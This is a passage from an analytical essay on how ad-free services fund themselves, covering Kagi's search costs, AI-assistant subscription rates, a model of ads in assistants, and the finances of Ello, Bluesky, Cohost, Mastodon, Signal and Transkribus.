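Kagi's subscribers tend to stay. Of the 210 people who subscribed on its first day in June 2022, 121 (58 percent) were still customers three years later. That is a loss of about a sixth each year, which most subscription businesses would accept. These early subscribers were enthusiasts from the technology forum Hacker News, so later customers may be less loyal.

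Finding new members is harder, much as it was for Neeva. Kagi reported in 2023 that it spent nothing on marketing because acquiring a search customer is so expensive, and that about 20 percent of its customers had come through its web browser, Orion. Apple's Safari browser does not let people add a search engine of their choice. Android phones in Europe offer a menu of search engines, but Kagi considers it nearly impossible for a product with only paying customers to get on it.

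Kagi also goes further than most companies in refusing engagement metrics. Gergely reports in *Taking on Google search* that its product has no click tracking or analytics, and that this makes development harder. Its staff rely on customers to report problems in forums with thousands of discussions. Kagi still measures some use, and publishes live counts of members and searches.

### The cost per search is partly in rivals' hands

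Kagi has small indexes of its own but takes most of its results from other companies, and the two largest suppliers depend on ad revenue. According to Kagi's January 2026 account, Microsoft's terms did not allow it to reorder Bing results or mix them with others. Microsoft then raised some of its prices as much as tenfold in 2023 and withdrew the service in August 2025. Google, Kagi said, would supply results only together with its ads. Kagi licenses results from smaller indexes such as Brave and Mojeek, but it buys Google-style results from third parties, an arrangement it wants to end. In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi, a company that collects and resells Google's results.

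Companies with no interest in helping Kagi therefore partly determine the term *c* in the break-even condition. An American court may change this. After ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, Judge Amit Mehta set out remedies in late 2025 that would require Google to supply search results to qualified competitors for five years without tying those results to its ads. Kagi expected Google to contest the details.

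Kagi says in a customer survey that an AI operation costs it a tenth to a hundredth as much as a search, and that this is why it includes an assistant in every plan. But even a service with a low cost per request becomes expensive when enough people use it for free. Kagi Translate, which was free to everyone, grew faster than the company had imagined, and in September 2026 Kagi ended unrestricted free access and apologized for doing so abruptly (Kagi, 2026). Free users now get a limited monthly allowance. Subscribers on most of the cheaper plans lost their fuller access in October, and a separate plan costs $8 a month.

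That plan will include up to $8 of AI use. If Kagi counts the use at roughly what it pays, a customer who uses the whole allowance contributes nothing toward salaries, and the plan makes money only because most customers will use less. So far Kagi has kept its promise about ads. It has responded to costs instead by changing its prices, its usage limits and the terms it had offered earlier customers.

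### Ads without profiles, and ads withdrawn

DuckDuckGo, a much larger alternative search engine than Kagi, is free. It shows ads that match the words of a search and does not build a profile of the person searching. Every user brings in a little money, so it does not have to find the small minority who would pay. DuckDuckGo had 0.89 percent of the world search market in October 2025, compared with Google's 90 percent, according to StatCounter figures that Kagi quotes. Kagi is too small to appear in the list.

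DuckDuckGo can show ads without breaking its privacy promise, but ads give it an incentive that Kagi lacks, because each additional search is another chance to show one. In Bing's experiment, worse results led people to search more. Those extra searches could earn an ad-funded company more money for a while, whether or not it knew who its users were. A company with Kagi's costs would lose money on them from the first day.

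Perplexity, an AI search engine that answers questions in prose, raised venture capital and grew much faster than Kagi. According to Gergely's figures from around the end of 2024, it handled 20 million queries a day, compared with Kagi's 750,000. It sold subscriptions, began to show ads in late 2024 and reportedly withdrew them in 2026. It may have withdrawn them because they reduced users' trust or because they brought in too little money to be worth the trouble, and only the first reason would encourage other companies to refuse ads. Either way, Perplexity had investors' money to support it while it experimented.

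### How many people pay for an assistant?

Bank records give the best estimate of what share of households pays for AI assistants. In *Not quite mAInstream*, Bowley and Wadford (2026) found that about 3 percent of Bank of America's customer households were paying for AI services early in the year. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* cites PNC Bank data that put the share at about 2 percent of American households. Consumer Edge, which analyzes card payments, found that between 2.4 and 3.7 percent of households in most income groups were paying in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 5 percent of households earning more than $150,000 a year.

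Surveys give much higher numbers. The market-research firm Parks Associates found that 22 percent of consumers in American households with internet access said they used a paid version of an AI tool in the second quarter of 2026. Some of them have it through an employer, and some may not know which version they use. The bank figures miss anyone who pays from an account elsewhere, but the three sets of records are similar enough that the true share of households that pay is probably close to 3 percent.

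The records differ much more on growth. Michigan Public reports that Bank of America's data show about 10 percent more paying households in February 2026 than a year earlier. Consumer Edge found that the share had roughly doubled, and PNC found an increase of 155 percent. A company planning to rely on subscriptions would reach very different conclusions depending on which figure it used.

Many more people use AI than pay for it. In a June 2025 Census Bureau survey, summarized in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?*, 57 percent of Americans had used AI tools. If about 3 percent of households pay, then roughly one in twenty of those that use AI does, the share Neeva hoped for. At $20 a month, a common price for an assistant, that comes to $1 a month in revenue per user, whether or not they pay. The average cost of serving a user has to stay below that for the company to have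 any money left for salaries.

A dollar may be enough, since companies can give free users cheaper models and fewer messages, and businesses also pay for AI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Michigan Public that OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers and could perhaps have four times as many, though he expected subscribers always to be a minority. In the PNC data, subscribers tended to stay. But a company that wants to offer most of the public a good free assistant has a strong reason to look for another source of revenue, and ChatGPT's ads were bringing in $1 billion in annualized revenue by the end of August 2026.

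Ads can also drive some customers toward ad-free products. Sarah Womer, who subscribes to several assistants, told Michigan Public that she prefers OpenAI's for booking vacations but uses Kagi to research products, because she worries that AI companies will favor their advertisers. An ad-free product can do well with customers like her, but most households don't pay for any assistant.

### Who gains when an assistant adds ads?

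Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, show with a mathematical model that ads can affect even the people who pay to avoid them. In the model, a company with no competitors offers a menu of plans that differ in quality, amount of advertising and price. People differ in how much they value quality, and the company can't tell who is who, so it has to design the menu to make each person choose the plan meant for them.

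In the main version of the model, a person's valuation *θ* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A plan has quality *q* (a better model, say, or more messages) and an ad load *α* between 0 and 1. Then:

- Benefit to the user = *θ* × *q* × (1 − *δα*) − price
- Ad revenue = *λqα* + *r*(*α* − *α*²/2)
- Cost of serving the user = *q*²/2

Here *δ* is the fraction of a plan's usefulness that a full load of ads destroys. Users may trust the answers less or hold back information the assistant needs. Ji and colleagues cite a survey by the research company Zappi in which 27 percent of American users said they would be less willing to use personalization once ads were introduced. *λ* is how much better answers increase the value of ads, because a longer and more detailed exchange reveals more about what someone wants to buy. The last parameter, *r*, is what ads earn regardless of quality.

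If the company can't sell ads, its best menu gives quality 2*θ* − 1 to the upper half of users and nothing to the lower half. It could sell the lower half a cheap plan at a profit, but some users on expensive plans would switch to it, and the company would lose more from them than it gained from the lower half. Ads change this because a better cheap plan also brings in money from advertisers.

For one of their charts, Ji and colleagues set *δ* at 0.6, *λ* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.15. With those values, their formulas give the following result.

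| Users, from lowest valuation to highest | Plan once there are ads | Compared with subscriptions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | Full ads, no useful service | No change |
| Next 42% | Full ads, useful service | Better off |
| Next 18% | Some ads | Worse off |
| Top 15% | No ads | Same service for 5 to 8% more |

The people in the last row never see an ad, but they pay more because the plans just below theirs have become worse, which gives them less reason to switch down. In the range that Ji and colleagues study, ads always increase the combined benefit to users and the company, but the company can take more than the whole increase, leaving users as a group worse off.

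A limit on ads can therefore help users, though the right limit is hard to find. In another example, a full ad load destroys 90 percent of a plan's usefulness (*δ* = 0.9, *λ* = 0.5, *r* = 0.18). Capping the ad load at 78 percent of the maximum makes the total benefit to users about 55 percent higher than with no cap, and about 18 percent higher than with a complete ban. The cap makes the cheap plans more useful, so the company has to offer premium customers a better deal to keep them from switching. The company still earns enough from ads to make the cheap plans worth offering.

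Some stricter caps in the same example are worse for users than a ban, because they remove most of the money that paid for service to the lower half but leave some of the damage from ads. In the table's example, where a quarter of users get nothing useful even with ads, a slight cap lowers the total benefit to users because it takes service away from those who had only just qualified for it. So the model supports a moderate limit only under some conditions, and no one has yet measured *δ* or *λ* for a real assistant.

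The model leaves out time spent and competition, which both matter for companies that refuse engagement metrics. Ads in the model make the service less useful, but they don't give the company an incentive to prolong conversations, which is the danger Anthropic cites as a reason for refusing ads. Without competition, a premium customer who dislikes the higher price has no rival to switch to.

Ji and colleagues also leave out fixed costs. They compare ads with a subscription service that can always afford to stay open, and they acknowledge that the comparison would be different if subscriptions could not cover the cost of the infrastructure, as Neeva's could not. Cheaper computing would ease the problem. In the model, as the cost of quality falls, the company improves its plans, moves more people to ad-free service and shows no one more ads than before. Cheaper computing would also help a company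 without ads, because a dollar a month per user would buy a better free assistant.

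## What happened to social networks that took venture capital and promised restraint?

Kagi can stay small because most of its money came from its founder and its customers. Ello and Bluesky, two social networks whose founders wanted an alternative to Facebook and Twitter, took venture capital instead. Ello wrote a ban on ads into its corporate charter, was sold within four years and went offline in 2023. Bluesky still carries no ads, but it has hardly any revenue and is only now starting to look for some.

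### Why a modest success counts as a failure

A venture capital fund invests money from outsiders such as pension funds, and typically has about ten years to turn its shares in companies back into cash. Suppose a fund has $100 million and pays $4 million each for a fifth of 25 companies. Its investors hope to triple their money. That isn't extravagant, because a stock-market investment growing 7 percent a year would nearly double in ten years with less risk. Leaving aside fees and later share issues that would shrink the fund's stakes, it might reach its target like this:

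| Outcome | Companies | Sale price of each | Fund's total share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 15 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Modest sale | 8 | $20 million | $32 million |
| Very large sale | 2 | $670 million | $268 million |

Two of the fund's 25 companies bring in nearly nine-tenths of the money. Nobody knows in advance which two, so the fund wants all 25 to try for a very large sale.

Now suppose one of the 25 is a social network with 100,000 members who each pay $5 a month. It takes in $6 million a year and spends $5 million, leaving a $1 million profit without selling ads. At 15 times its yearly profit, the company is worth $15 million and the fund's 20% stake is worth $3 million, less than the $4 million the fund paid. If the company distributed all its profit to shareholders every year, the fund would need 20 years to recover its investment. If all 25 companies did this well, the fund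 would still lose a quarter of its money.

The strain can therefore arise even when investors aren't greedy. When such a company stops growing, its investors can press it to find another source of revenue, look for a buyer or decline to put in more money. For a social network, the obvious source is advertising. *The Quiet Death of Ello's Big Dreams*, a blog post about Ello's end, adds that investors can often remove a chief executive to get a better return. Founders who keep a majority of the shares can resist being removed, but they can't make anyone fund the company.

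### Ello banned ads and had little else to sell

Paul Budnitz, an artist and entrepreneur in Vermont, launched Ello with six co-founders on August 7, 2014. In a manifesto on its homepage, the company told visitors that advertisers owned their social network: "You are the product that's bought and sold." It said Ello would be a partnership between the people who made things and the people who used them.

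Ello's site did not disclose that the company already had a venture investor. Roberts (2014), in *Ello is starting to look more like a business*, reported that FreshTracks Capital, a Vermont firm, had invested $435,000 in March. Some sympathetic observers assumed it had none. Wordyard's *Remove blindfold before embarking to utopia* (2014) quotes one of them, the writer Quinn Norton, who believed that Ello could not keep its promises if it took venture capital.

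Andy Baio, a writer and festival organizer, was the first to point out the investment in Ello. In 2024, he recalled worrying that Ello's values were now aligned with its investors (quoted in Reece, 2024). He thought that more money and more pressure would lead the company to do things that its members, and perhaps even its founders, didn't want. According to Ingram, the founders told reporters at the time that pressure to make money would not be a problem.

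In late September 2014, drag performers began moving to Ello as Facebook enforced its real-name rule, which could have exposed some gay and transgender users. *Ello is the doomed utopia we cant stop building* reports that requests to join Ello rose from 4,000 an hour on a Thursday to 40,000 an hour the next day. Ello admitted people by invitation only, and Budnitz said that millions were on a waiting list it could not handle technically.

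On October 23, Ello announced that it had raised another $5.5 million in a round led by FreshTracks, Bullet Time Ventures and Foundry Group. It also announced that it had become a public benefit corporation. Its charter barred it from ever making money by selling ads or user data, and required any buyer of the company to follow the same rules. Digital Trends described these as legal requirements rather than guidelines.

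Having ruled out making money from ads and data, Ello planned to sell small features, such as a different look for the site, for $1 or $2 each. A feature brings in money only once, unlike a subscription, so Ello would have had to sell 3 million of the $2 features every year to match the $6 million a year of the imaginary network above. Interest was already fading when the charter came out. Roberts noted that a member with fewer than 1,000 followers could rank among Ello's 100 most followed.

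Ello's charter still allowed some activity close to advertising. Netflix and Sonos had pages on Ello, which one digital strategist considered a form of advertising. After releasing a mobile app, Ello also paid Facebook to show an anti-advertising campaign, International Business Times reported.

Budnitz left in 2016, and in 2018 Talenthouse, a company that connected artists with brands, bought Ello. By then Ello had become mainly a place for artists to show their work. In June 2023 Ello's servers began returning errors, and nine years of posts, artwork and songs became inaccessible, according to Baio's 2024 account, quoted in *Ello?* (2024), a discussion on the web forum MetaFilter.

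### Did anyone break Ello's charter?

The network probably didn't break its promises about ads and data. Baio had warned of trouble from the start and had good reason to mention a breach, but the passages quoted in that discussion describe none, and nobody else seems to have reported one. This is stronger evidence that the network ran no ads than that it sold no data, because any member could have seen ads, but a company can sell data without its users noticing.

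The charter failed to protect members because none of its three rules required an owner to keep the site running, warn people before it closed or let them take their work elsewhere. Talenthouse could let the servers fail without breaking any of them. Archive Team, a volunteer group that saves copies of dying websites, recorded an early assurance from Ello that it would add a way to export posts "soon". One artist in the MetaFilter discussion had not much minded the sale to Talenthouse but was angry about the site's closure, and thought members deserved at least a few weeks' notice.

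People still disagree about how much venture capital was to blame for Ello's failure. In one discussion, Baio argued that a decision the founders made before launch led to a predictable outcome that no manifesto or corporate restriction could change. Another participant replied that Ello never earned enough to cover its costs and would have failed anyway. A former consultant to Budnitz said Ello would not have existed without venture capital. A fourth participant pointed out that investment lets a company spend faster, which can leave it with higher costs.

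Ello's accounts are not public, so it is hard to separate these explanations. Ello kept its ban on ads and ran short of other things to sell, which does not fit the simplest version of Baio's warning, that investors push a company into selling ads. The investors' money probably mattered more to what happened next. Ello's investors could recover money only through a sale, whereas a company with a few employees and nobody to repay might have carried on for the artists who liked it, much as Kagi has for its subscribers.

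### Bluesky has users but almost no revenue

Bluesky began as a project inside Twitter and later became an independent public benefit corporation. Its app looks much like the old Twitter but runs on the AT Protocol, a published set of rules for saving and exchanging posts that any developer can use. Each user's posts and list of contacts are stored in a personal data store that the user can move between companies' servers. Users can also choose among more than 100,000 feeds made by other people, so the company does not have to impose a single ranking based on engagement.

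Bluesky has raised $123 million in all, according to *Atmosphere の経済* (Nighthaven, 2026). Most of it came in a Series B round (*Bluesky announces 100M Series B after CEO transition*). Bluesky had 24 million registered users in December 2024 and 44.8 million in June 2026, when *Bluesky launches group chats and pivots to communities as growth stalls* (Dina, 2026) reported that growth had stalled. By August it had about 45 million.

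Far fewer people use Bluesky on a given day. In AT Protocol's *Not Just Us* (2026), an interview on Bluesky's own site, chief executive Toni Schneider spoke of "millions" of daily users without giving a number. When asked elsewhere about progress, Schneider cited downloads of its developer tools and the number of apps active on the network each day, which had doubled since January to nearly 1,000. Bluesky sends about 2 million clicks a day to publishers and does not demote posts that link to other sites. It has largely given up time spent as a goal but still seeks growth, with Schneider aiming for a billion people on the protocol in ten years.

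So far Bluesky has earned money mainly from selling T-shirts and internet domains, which people can use as account names. In 2025 a $40 shirt mocking Mark Zuckerberg brought in more in one day than domains had in two years. The company announced a subscription in October 2024, according to the *ATmosphere Report*, a newsletter about the network. Two months later, the proposed subscription was $8 a month and included a profile badge, longer videos and statistics on one's posts. It had still not launched in September 2026.

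Jay Graber, who had led Bluesky for six years, stepped down as chief executive in March 2026 to work on new products, and Toni Schneider took over as interim chief executive. PPC Land's *Bluesky taps WordPress veteran Toni Schneider as interim CEO* notes that Schneider was a partner at True Ventures, one of Bluesky's investors, and had earlier run Automattic, the company behind the blogging service WordPress.com. Schneider took the job permanently in July and remains a part-time partner at True. Сизов (2026), in *Bluesky запроваджує вільний рух коштів у мережі*, reported that some users joked that the appointment was the beginning of the end.

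In October 2026 Schneider and Rose Wang, the chief operating officer, said Bluesky would introduce payments within months. EconoTimes' *Bluesky Plans Network-Wide Payment Tools as It Seeks Revenue Beyond Ads* (2026) describes tools for the buying, selling and fundraising that people already do on the network. *Bluesky is prioritizing building its own payment platform* (2024) had already quoted Wang describing a system in which creators would keep most of the money and Bluesky would take a percentage.

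By a rough calculation, Bluesky needs much more revenue to satisfy its investors than to support itself. The calculation assumes that Bluesky costs $20 million a year to run, with 50 employees, servers and outside moderators. It also assumes that investors own half the company and want to triple their $123 million, and that a buyer would pay five times annual revenue. Bluesky would then have to be worth about $740 million. The table uses a 5 percent fee, the rate that Leaflet, a publishing company on the same protocol, plans to charge.

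| Goal | Revenue needed per year | Subscribers at $8 a month | Or payments at a 5% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover its costs | $20 million | 210,000 | $400 million |
| Triple the investors' money | $148 million | 1.5 million | $3 billion |

Bluesky could cover its costs if about one in 200 registered users subscribed, but satisfying its investors would take about one in 30, and many registered users no longer open the app. Relying on payments looks even harder, since $3 billion a year comes to about $66 per registered account before card-processing charges. None of these assumptions comes from Bluesky, but moderate changes to them would still leave a large gap between the two rows.

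### What Bluesky has ruled out

Schneider has rejected some sources of income more firmly than others. In The Verge's interview *Bluesky’s new CEO wants a big tent, not a bubble*, Schneider said that Bluesky "will start monetizing this year". The interviewer suggested that Bluesky could either let newsletters advertise for subscribers or take a percentage of each new subscription. "It would definitely be the latter," Schneider answered, and only on sales that Bluesky had helped bring about. Schneider also ruled out cryptocurrency, with the words "definitely not a crypto approach".

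Schneider has stated a preference about ads but has not made a permanent promise. The headline of *Interview with Swiss-born Toni Schneider, CEO of Bluesky* (Fichter and Seemann, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Advertising will not be our main business," which leaves room for it to be a smaller one. He is also content for others to sell ads on the network, telling The Verge, "You can build an ad network if you want." Before Flipboard bought Graze in August 2026, Graze was already placing ads in feeds that people read on Bluesky.

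Bluesky has promised less than Ello did. Ello's charter permanently banned ads and bound any buyer of the company, whereas Bluesky's directors could introduce ads without contradicting what the chief executive has said. Nighthaven says Bluesky has chosen not to run ads, sell placement in feeds or sell data for AI training, among other things, and expects investors to want those choices reversed.

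Taking a percentage of sales would at least give Bluesky a different incentive than advertising does, because it would earn nothing from an extra hour of scrolling that led to no purchase. But it would still have a reason to show people posts that sell things, and if it began ranking posts by the commission they earned, users might have trouble telling their feeds from advertising.

### Does openness discipline Bluesky or starve it?

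Bluesky's executives argue that the protocol forces them to keep their promises because it makes leaving easy. "We couldn’t keep you in it even if we wanted to," Schneider told The Verge. If the app filled with ads, a user could open another app on the same protocol and find the same posts and friends there. People who leave an ordinary social network lose their connections to those friends.

Bluesky is also giving away control that a future owner might abuse. It is moving the directory that matches accounts to their owners to a nonprofit in Switzerland. Bluesky will fund the nonprofit for the first year, after which it is supposed to rely on donations. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has begun work on taking over the protocol. When an attack took Bluesky down for several hours in 2026, Blacksky, a separate service built for Black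 users, kept running, which is some evidence that the network can work without Bluesky.

This discipline works only if people would leave. Schneider acknowledges that many Bluesky users have never heard of the wider network. Most people also stick with the defaults, as Meta found with hidden like counts. A modest number of ads might drive away only a few people, though probably the most active ones.

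Nighthaven argues the opposite, that the same openness prevents Bluesky from charging in the usual ways. Posts on the protocol are public, so anyone who knows how can read them without paying, even if an app puts them behind a paywall. Bluesky also can't easily charge for its app, because other apps show the same posts. Payments have the same problem, because if Bluesky charges sellers much more than its rivals do, they can switch and keep the same audience. *Piloting paid memberships for the open social web!* (brendan, 2026) announced a 5 percent fee for Leaflet, which it described as half of what the newsletter service Substack charges, and Blacksky Cash has a waiting list for its own payments and fundraising.

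Twitter faced a similar conflict and closed its network. *If I ran Bluesky Product* reports that other companies' apps once carried more than 80 percent of Twitter's traffic. Those apps stood in the way of ad revenue, so Twitter restricted them. Masnick and Beadon's site Techdirt also attributes the closure to commercial pressure on a single company that controlled the whole system. Mike Masnick now sits on Bluesky's board. Once other organizations run the directory and the protocol, Bluesky will find it much harder to close its network, which protects users but removes one way for investors to get their money back.

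Some of Nighthaven's obstacles may be temporary. In August 2026 Bluesky released an early version of private spaces, which let people restrict who can see a post and so make it possible to sell access. Bluesky has also begun offering paid support to companies that build on the protocol, while keeping its existing services free. Wang points to WordPress as proof that an open system can support a profitable company. Wang says the business around WordPress is worth $10 billion, of which about $1 billion goes to Automattic and the rest to others. But Automattic's main product is hosting, which people expect to pay for, and Schneider accepts that this makes it a somewhat different case.

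If Bluesky cannot earn enough, its investors may sell it or let it close, as happened with Ello. Its users would be better off than Ello's members were if another service was willing to host their data and had the money to do so. An ad-free app could then remain available even if Bluesky closed.

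## Can donations or member ownership replace investors?

An organization without venture investors doesn't need the very large sale that a fund hopes for, but it must still cover its costs. Cohost, a social network, borrowed from a friend of its founders and closed in 2024, a little over two years after it opened. Mastodon, another social network, and Signal, a messaging app, rely mostly on donations. Both are still running, though small gifts from users have not covered the costs of either. Transkribus, a service that uses AI to read old handwriting, is also still running and belongs to a cooperative whose members include its customers.

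### Cohost had loyal subscribers and one lender

The Anti Software Software Club, a small not-for-profit company owned by its workers, opened Cohost to the public in June 2022. It rejected ads, algorithmic feeds and growth for its own sake. In a manifesto two years earlier, the founders had promised to "never, under any circumstances, sell equity to non-employees". Instead, they borrowed from a friend who had grown rich as an early employee of a startup, giving the friend interest-bearing bonds with Cohost's source code as collateral.

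*Cohost's Financials* (2024) is one user's reconstruction of the company's accounts from its own updates. Those updates skipped months and changed reporting periods, so the figures are approximate.

| Date | Monthly active users | Subscribers | Monthly subscription revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 4,314 | 476 | $2,223 |
| November 2022 | 37,000 | 1,852 | $8,648 |
| June 2023 | 12,000 | 1,900 | $9,008 |
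| November 2023 | 21,142 | 2,576 | $14,367 |

The jump in November 2022 followed Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Two-thirds of those active users had left by the following June, but the number of subscribers rose slightly. By November 2023, about 12 percent of active users were paying, more than twice the share Neeva had hoped for.

Cohost's problem was its fixed costs. In 2023 it spent about $45,000 a month, including $36,000 on pay, taxes and health insurance for four people. The average user brought in more money than they cost to serve, but Cohost had far too few users to cover four salaries.

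In June 2023 the company announced that it wouldn't be able to pay its staff on July 15. Users responded by buying extra subscriptions, and the friend lent more. In March 2024 it had enough money to last until early April, and it hadn't been able to reach the friend for over a month. It couldn't hand the code to volunteers because the code was collateral for the loans. The reconstruction puts the total debt at about $1 million by November 2023, but half of that is a guess about the years before launch.

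A second lender then provided money on condition that Cohost publish regular financial updates, according to the blogger osteophage. Smith (2024) reports in *Can Weird Creatures Survive?* that the last update before the closure showed losses had doubled in a month and income had fallen by nearly half. On September 9, 2024, the company announced that Cohost would close, blaming burnout and a lack of money, though it had apparently kept its promises to the end.

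### Were the salaries too high?

osteophage argues that the owners wanted salaries close to six figures while refusing the kinds of revenue that usually pay for them. Each of the four earned $94,616 a year, which is modest for American software developers but high for a small social network. The comparison is with Dreamwidth, a blogging site that has run since 2009 without ads or outside investors by selling premium features to its users. One of Dreamwidth's founders agreed that Cohost's numbers were unrealistic.

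But lower salaries alone would not have saved Cohost. Its costs other than pay were nearly $9,000 a month in 2023, and subscriptions were bringing in about $14,500 a month by March 2024. That left about $5,500 a month for staff, when one person cost $9,000. Even if all four staff had taken half pay, the company would have been about $12,000 short every month. It could afford only one part-time employee, so it needed a smaller staff or more users.

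The company's plans for more revenue were not promising. It wanted to let users pay one another and to keep 5 percent of each payment, but covering its monthly loss of $41,000 that way would have required $820,000 a month in payments, or $68 from every active user. In May 2024 it dropped one of these plans after finding that the plan broke the rules of its payment processor, Stripe. Some users blamed Stripe for the closure, but osteophage points out that Stripe had listed the restrictions in January.

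Cohost's management made its problems worse. In 2022 the company left a payroll out of its calculations and overestimated its year-end cash by $23,000. For about three years it also paid almost nothing for a service that speeds up web page delivery, because the supplier had forgotten to end a free trial contract. When Cohost switched suppliers, the same kind of service cost $4,850 a month.

Smith suggests that Cohost suffered because it stayed separate while other new networks were connecting to one another. osteophage replies that joining a wider network would have saved little, because hosting was a small part of the costs and Cohost paid its one moderator a fixed salary. This reply addresses only costs, and a connected Cohost might still have reached more people. Mastodon has been part of such a network from the start, though, and its experience suggests that connection doesn't necessarily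 keep users.

### Mastodon depends on a few large gifts

Mastodon, which Eugen Rochko started in 2016, is free software for running a social network. It carries no ads. Anyone can set up a server, and people on different servers can follow one another. The organization that develops the software runs two large servers, but most of the thousands of others belong to volunteers, clubs and institutions.

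Mastodon took in €2.2 million in 2024 and spent €774,000, three-quarters of it on staff, according to its annual report. Recurring small donors gave €249,000, and fewer than 1 percent of users donated regularly. Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, gave $1.6 million, roughly two-thirds of the year's income. Without that gift, Mastodon would have spent slightly more than it received.

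Mastodon received this money while it was losing users. Its monthly active users fell from 1.51 million to 938,000 during 2024, while registered accounts rose by 5 percent. The organization aimed to reach 2 million monthly users in 2025, but *Why does this chart just go down?* (Birchler, 2026) shows from Mastodon's own statistics that the decline continued. By October 2026 it had 10.5 million accounts but about 730,000 active users. Birchler estimates that 3 to 5 percent of those who had joined since Musk bought Twitter were still there, although some of the lost accounts were surely bots or duplicates.

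Birchler, who has donated to Mastodon several times, does not think a network needs hundreds of millions of users, but worries that so few people stay. Mastodon may lose some users because it refuses to chase engagement, as the experiments with chronological feeds would suggest. That can't explain all the losses, because Mastodon has never had an engagement algorithm to remove and some newcomers find it hard to use. The organization spent much of 2026 trying to make it easier to use. Version 5.0, which it released on December 2, is meant to be easier to learn and also lets people hide the counts of likes and replies (Mastodon, 2026).

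Rochko stepped down as chief executive in November 2025. In a farewell post, he wrote that a decade of small slights had worn him down and that a particularly bad exchange with a user had made him reconsider his role (Mastodon (2025)). The organization paid him €1 million for the trademark, other assets and ten years of work at less than a market salary. In 2024 it spent €5,000 a month on his pay. His successor, Hlatky, wrote that Rochko had turned down earlier offers, some for more than ten times as much.

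The payment was part of a plan to ensure that no one person could own Mastodon. In 2024 the German tax office withdrew the charitable status of the company that employed most of the staff, which automatically made it legally for-profit. Mastodon had already set up an American nonprofit, which was to hold the trademark until a new Belgian nonprofit could take over. It hoped to create the Belgian nonprofit by mid-2025, but Mastodon's *Administrative updates* (2026) still listed this as a next step in February. During the transition, Mastodon's intention to serve users rather than shareholders has depended more on the people in charge than on the German company's legal form.

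Large donors remained essential after 2024. Mastodon's *The Future is Ours to Build* (2025) credits Atwood and the Atwood family with €2.2 million, which may include the 2024 gifts. Individual donations in the fundraising drive totaled €337,000 over twelve months. Mastodon also has public funders and customers. It hosts a server for the European Commission and has a support contract with the German state of Schleswig-Holstein. In April 2026 it announced a €614,000 agreement with Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays for improvements to widely used open software. The work will take about two years, and €90,000 of the money is for other projects.

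### Signal borrowed from a founder of WhatsApp

Signal is a free messaging app that encrypts conversations so even its operator cannot read them. A nonprofit foundation runs it without ads. Brian Acton, who had made a fortune from the sale of WhatsApp, helped start the foundation in 2018 and lent it the money to grow.

Signal costs far more to run than Mastodon, partly because Signal itself carries all its users' messages and calls, while volunteers pay for most of Mastodon's servers. WIRED reported that infrastructure alone cost Signal $14 million a year. In November 2023 the organization estimated that it would need about $50 million a year by 2025, according to CyberInsider's *Signal estimates operational costs to reach 50 million by 2025*.

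Its income has been catching up with its costs:

| Year | Revenue | Costs | Share of costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $12.8 million | $33.1 million | 39% |
| 2024 | $29.4 million | $38.0 million | 77% |

The 2021 figures come from tax filings published by ProPublica. The 2024 revenue comes from Impala's *Signal Technology Foundation* and the 2024 costs from Siviq. Impala and Siviq both summarize such filings. Signal does not regularly publish a count of its users. If it had 50 million, its 2024 costs would be 76 cents per user.

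It is harder to say how much of this small donors pay. In 2023 Signal received $22.7 million in contributions and another $10.3 million from what its accounts call program services, according to Cause IQ. The contributions would have covered about 60 percent of the following year's costs, so small donations cover at most about that share. Charitable foundations probably gave only a small part of the contributions, since Grantable's *Signal Technology Foundation* finds just $6.4 million in recorded grants from 2020 to 2025, including $2 million from the Musk Foundation. Most of the rest presumably came from individuals, but the totals do not separate small gifts from large ones, so small donations may cover much less.

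Acton's loan looks smaller in the accounts than it was. Signal had borrowed about $105 million from him by the end of 2018, free of interest and not due until 2068. Yet Siviq lists loans from officers at only $33.8 million, up from $32.9 million a year earlier. The likely explanation is that the accounts show what the future repayment is worth now. The listed debt grew by 2.66 percent over the year, and at that rate:

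$105 million ÷ 1.0266^43 ≈ $34 million

The debt therefore probably grew because repayment was a year closer, not because Acton lent more. An ordinary lender would have charged interest for those fifty years, so much of the loan was in effect a gift.

The arrangement gives one person a great deal of influence. Acton is the foundation's only legal member, and a nonprofit's members typically choose its directors. According to the same filing, he was also its president and chief executive. Nothing in the accounts suggests that he has used this position to push Signal toward ads or faster growth, and he drew no salary. But users who trust Signal to keep its promises are also trusting him and his eventual successor.

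### Transkribus belongs to its customers

Transkribus turns photographs of historical documents into searchable text. Researchers at the University of Innsbruck and their partners developed it with money from the European Union. In 2019 they founded READ-COOP, a European cooperative society, to keep the service running once the research grants ended. The cooperative's members include archives, libraries, universities and individual researchers.

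Members buy shares in the cooperative, and European law by default gives each member one vote, however many shares they hold. So an archive can't take control by buying more shares, and a venture fund would have little reason to try. But these shares raise modest sums. If 200 institutions each bought one for €1,000, the cooperative would raise €200,000, about a third of what Mastodon spent on staff in 2024.

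Such a service therefore has to get most of its operating money from sales. Transkribus sells credits, which customers spend to have the software transcribe their pages. An archive with a large collection needs many more credits than someone with a box of family letters, so institutions can fund a service that individuals use only occasionally.

Credits tie the cooperative's income to use. A customer who processes twice as many pages pays roughly twice as much, whereas a Kagi subscriber who searches twice as often pays the same. But an archive with 100,000 letters has a limited amount of work to do, and it would pay to process them again only if the first result was poor or the software had improved. The cooperative could in principle earn more by doing the work badly, but its own members would pay some of the extra charges, and they can vote out the directors.

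This makes Transkribus a useful example of member ownership, but a weak test of whether a product can survive without pursuing engagement. People use it to transcribe handwriting rather than to pass the time, so it never had to give up ads or long sessions.

Few other AI cooperatives exist, and none runs a general assistant at close to ChatGPT's scale. Cost is probably the main reason. Developers of leading models spend billions of dollars before they know what a model will earn, and a cooperative can't offer outside investors a large return for that risk. READ-COOP started with technology that public grants had already paid for, and it does one specialized job. A cooperative assistant could avoid training costs by renting a model or running one that its developer had released for free. It would still have to pay for computing for every question members asked, and if it rented the model,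 it would depend on a supplier much as Kagi does for search results.

### What takes the place of investors?

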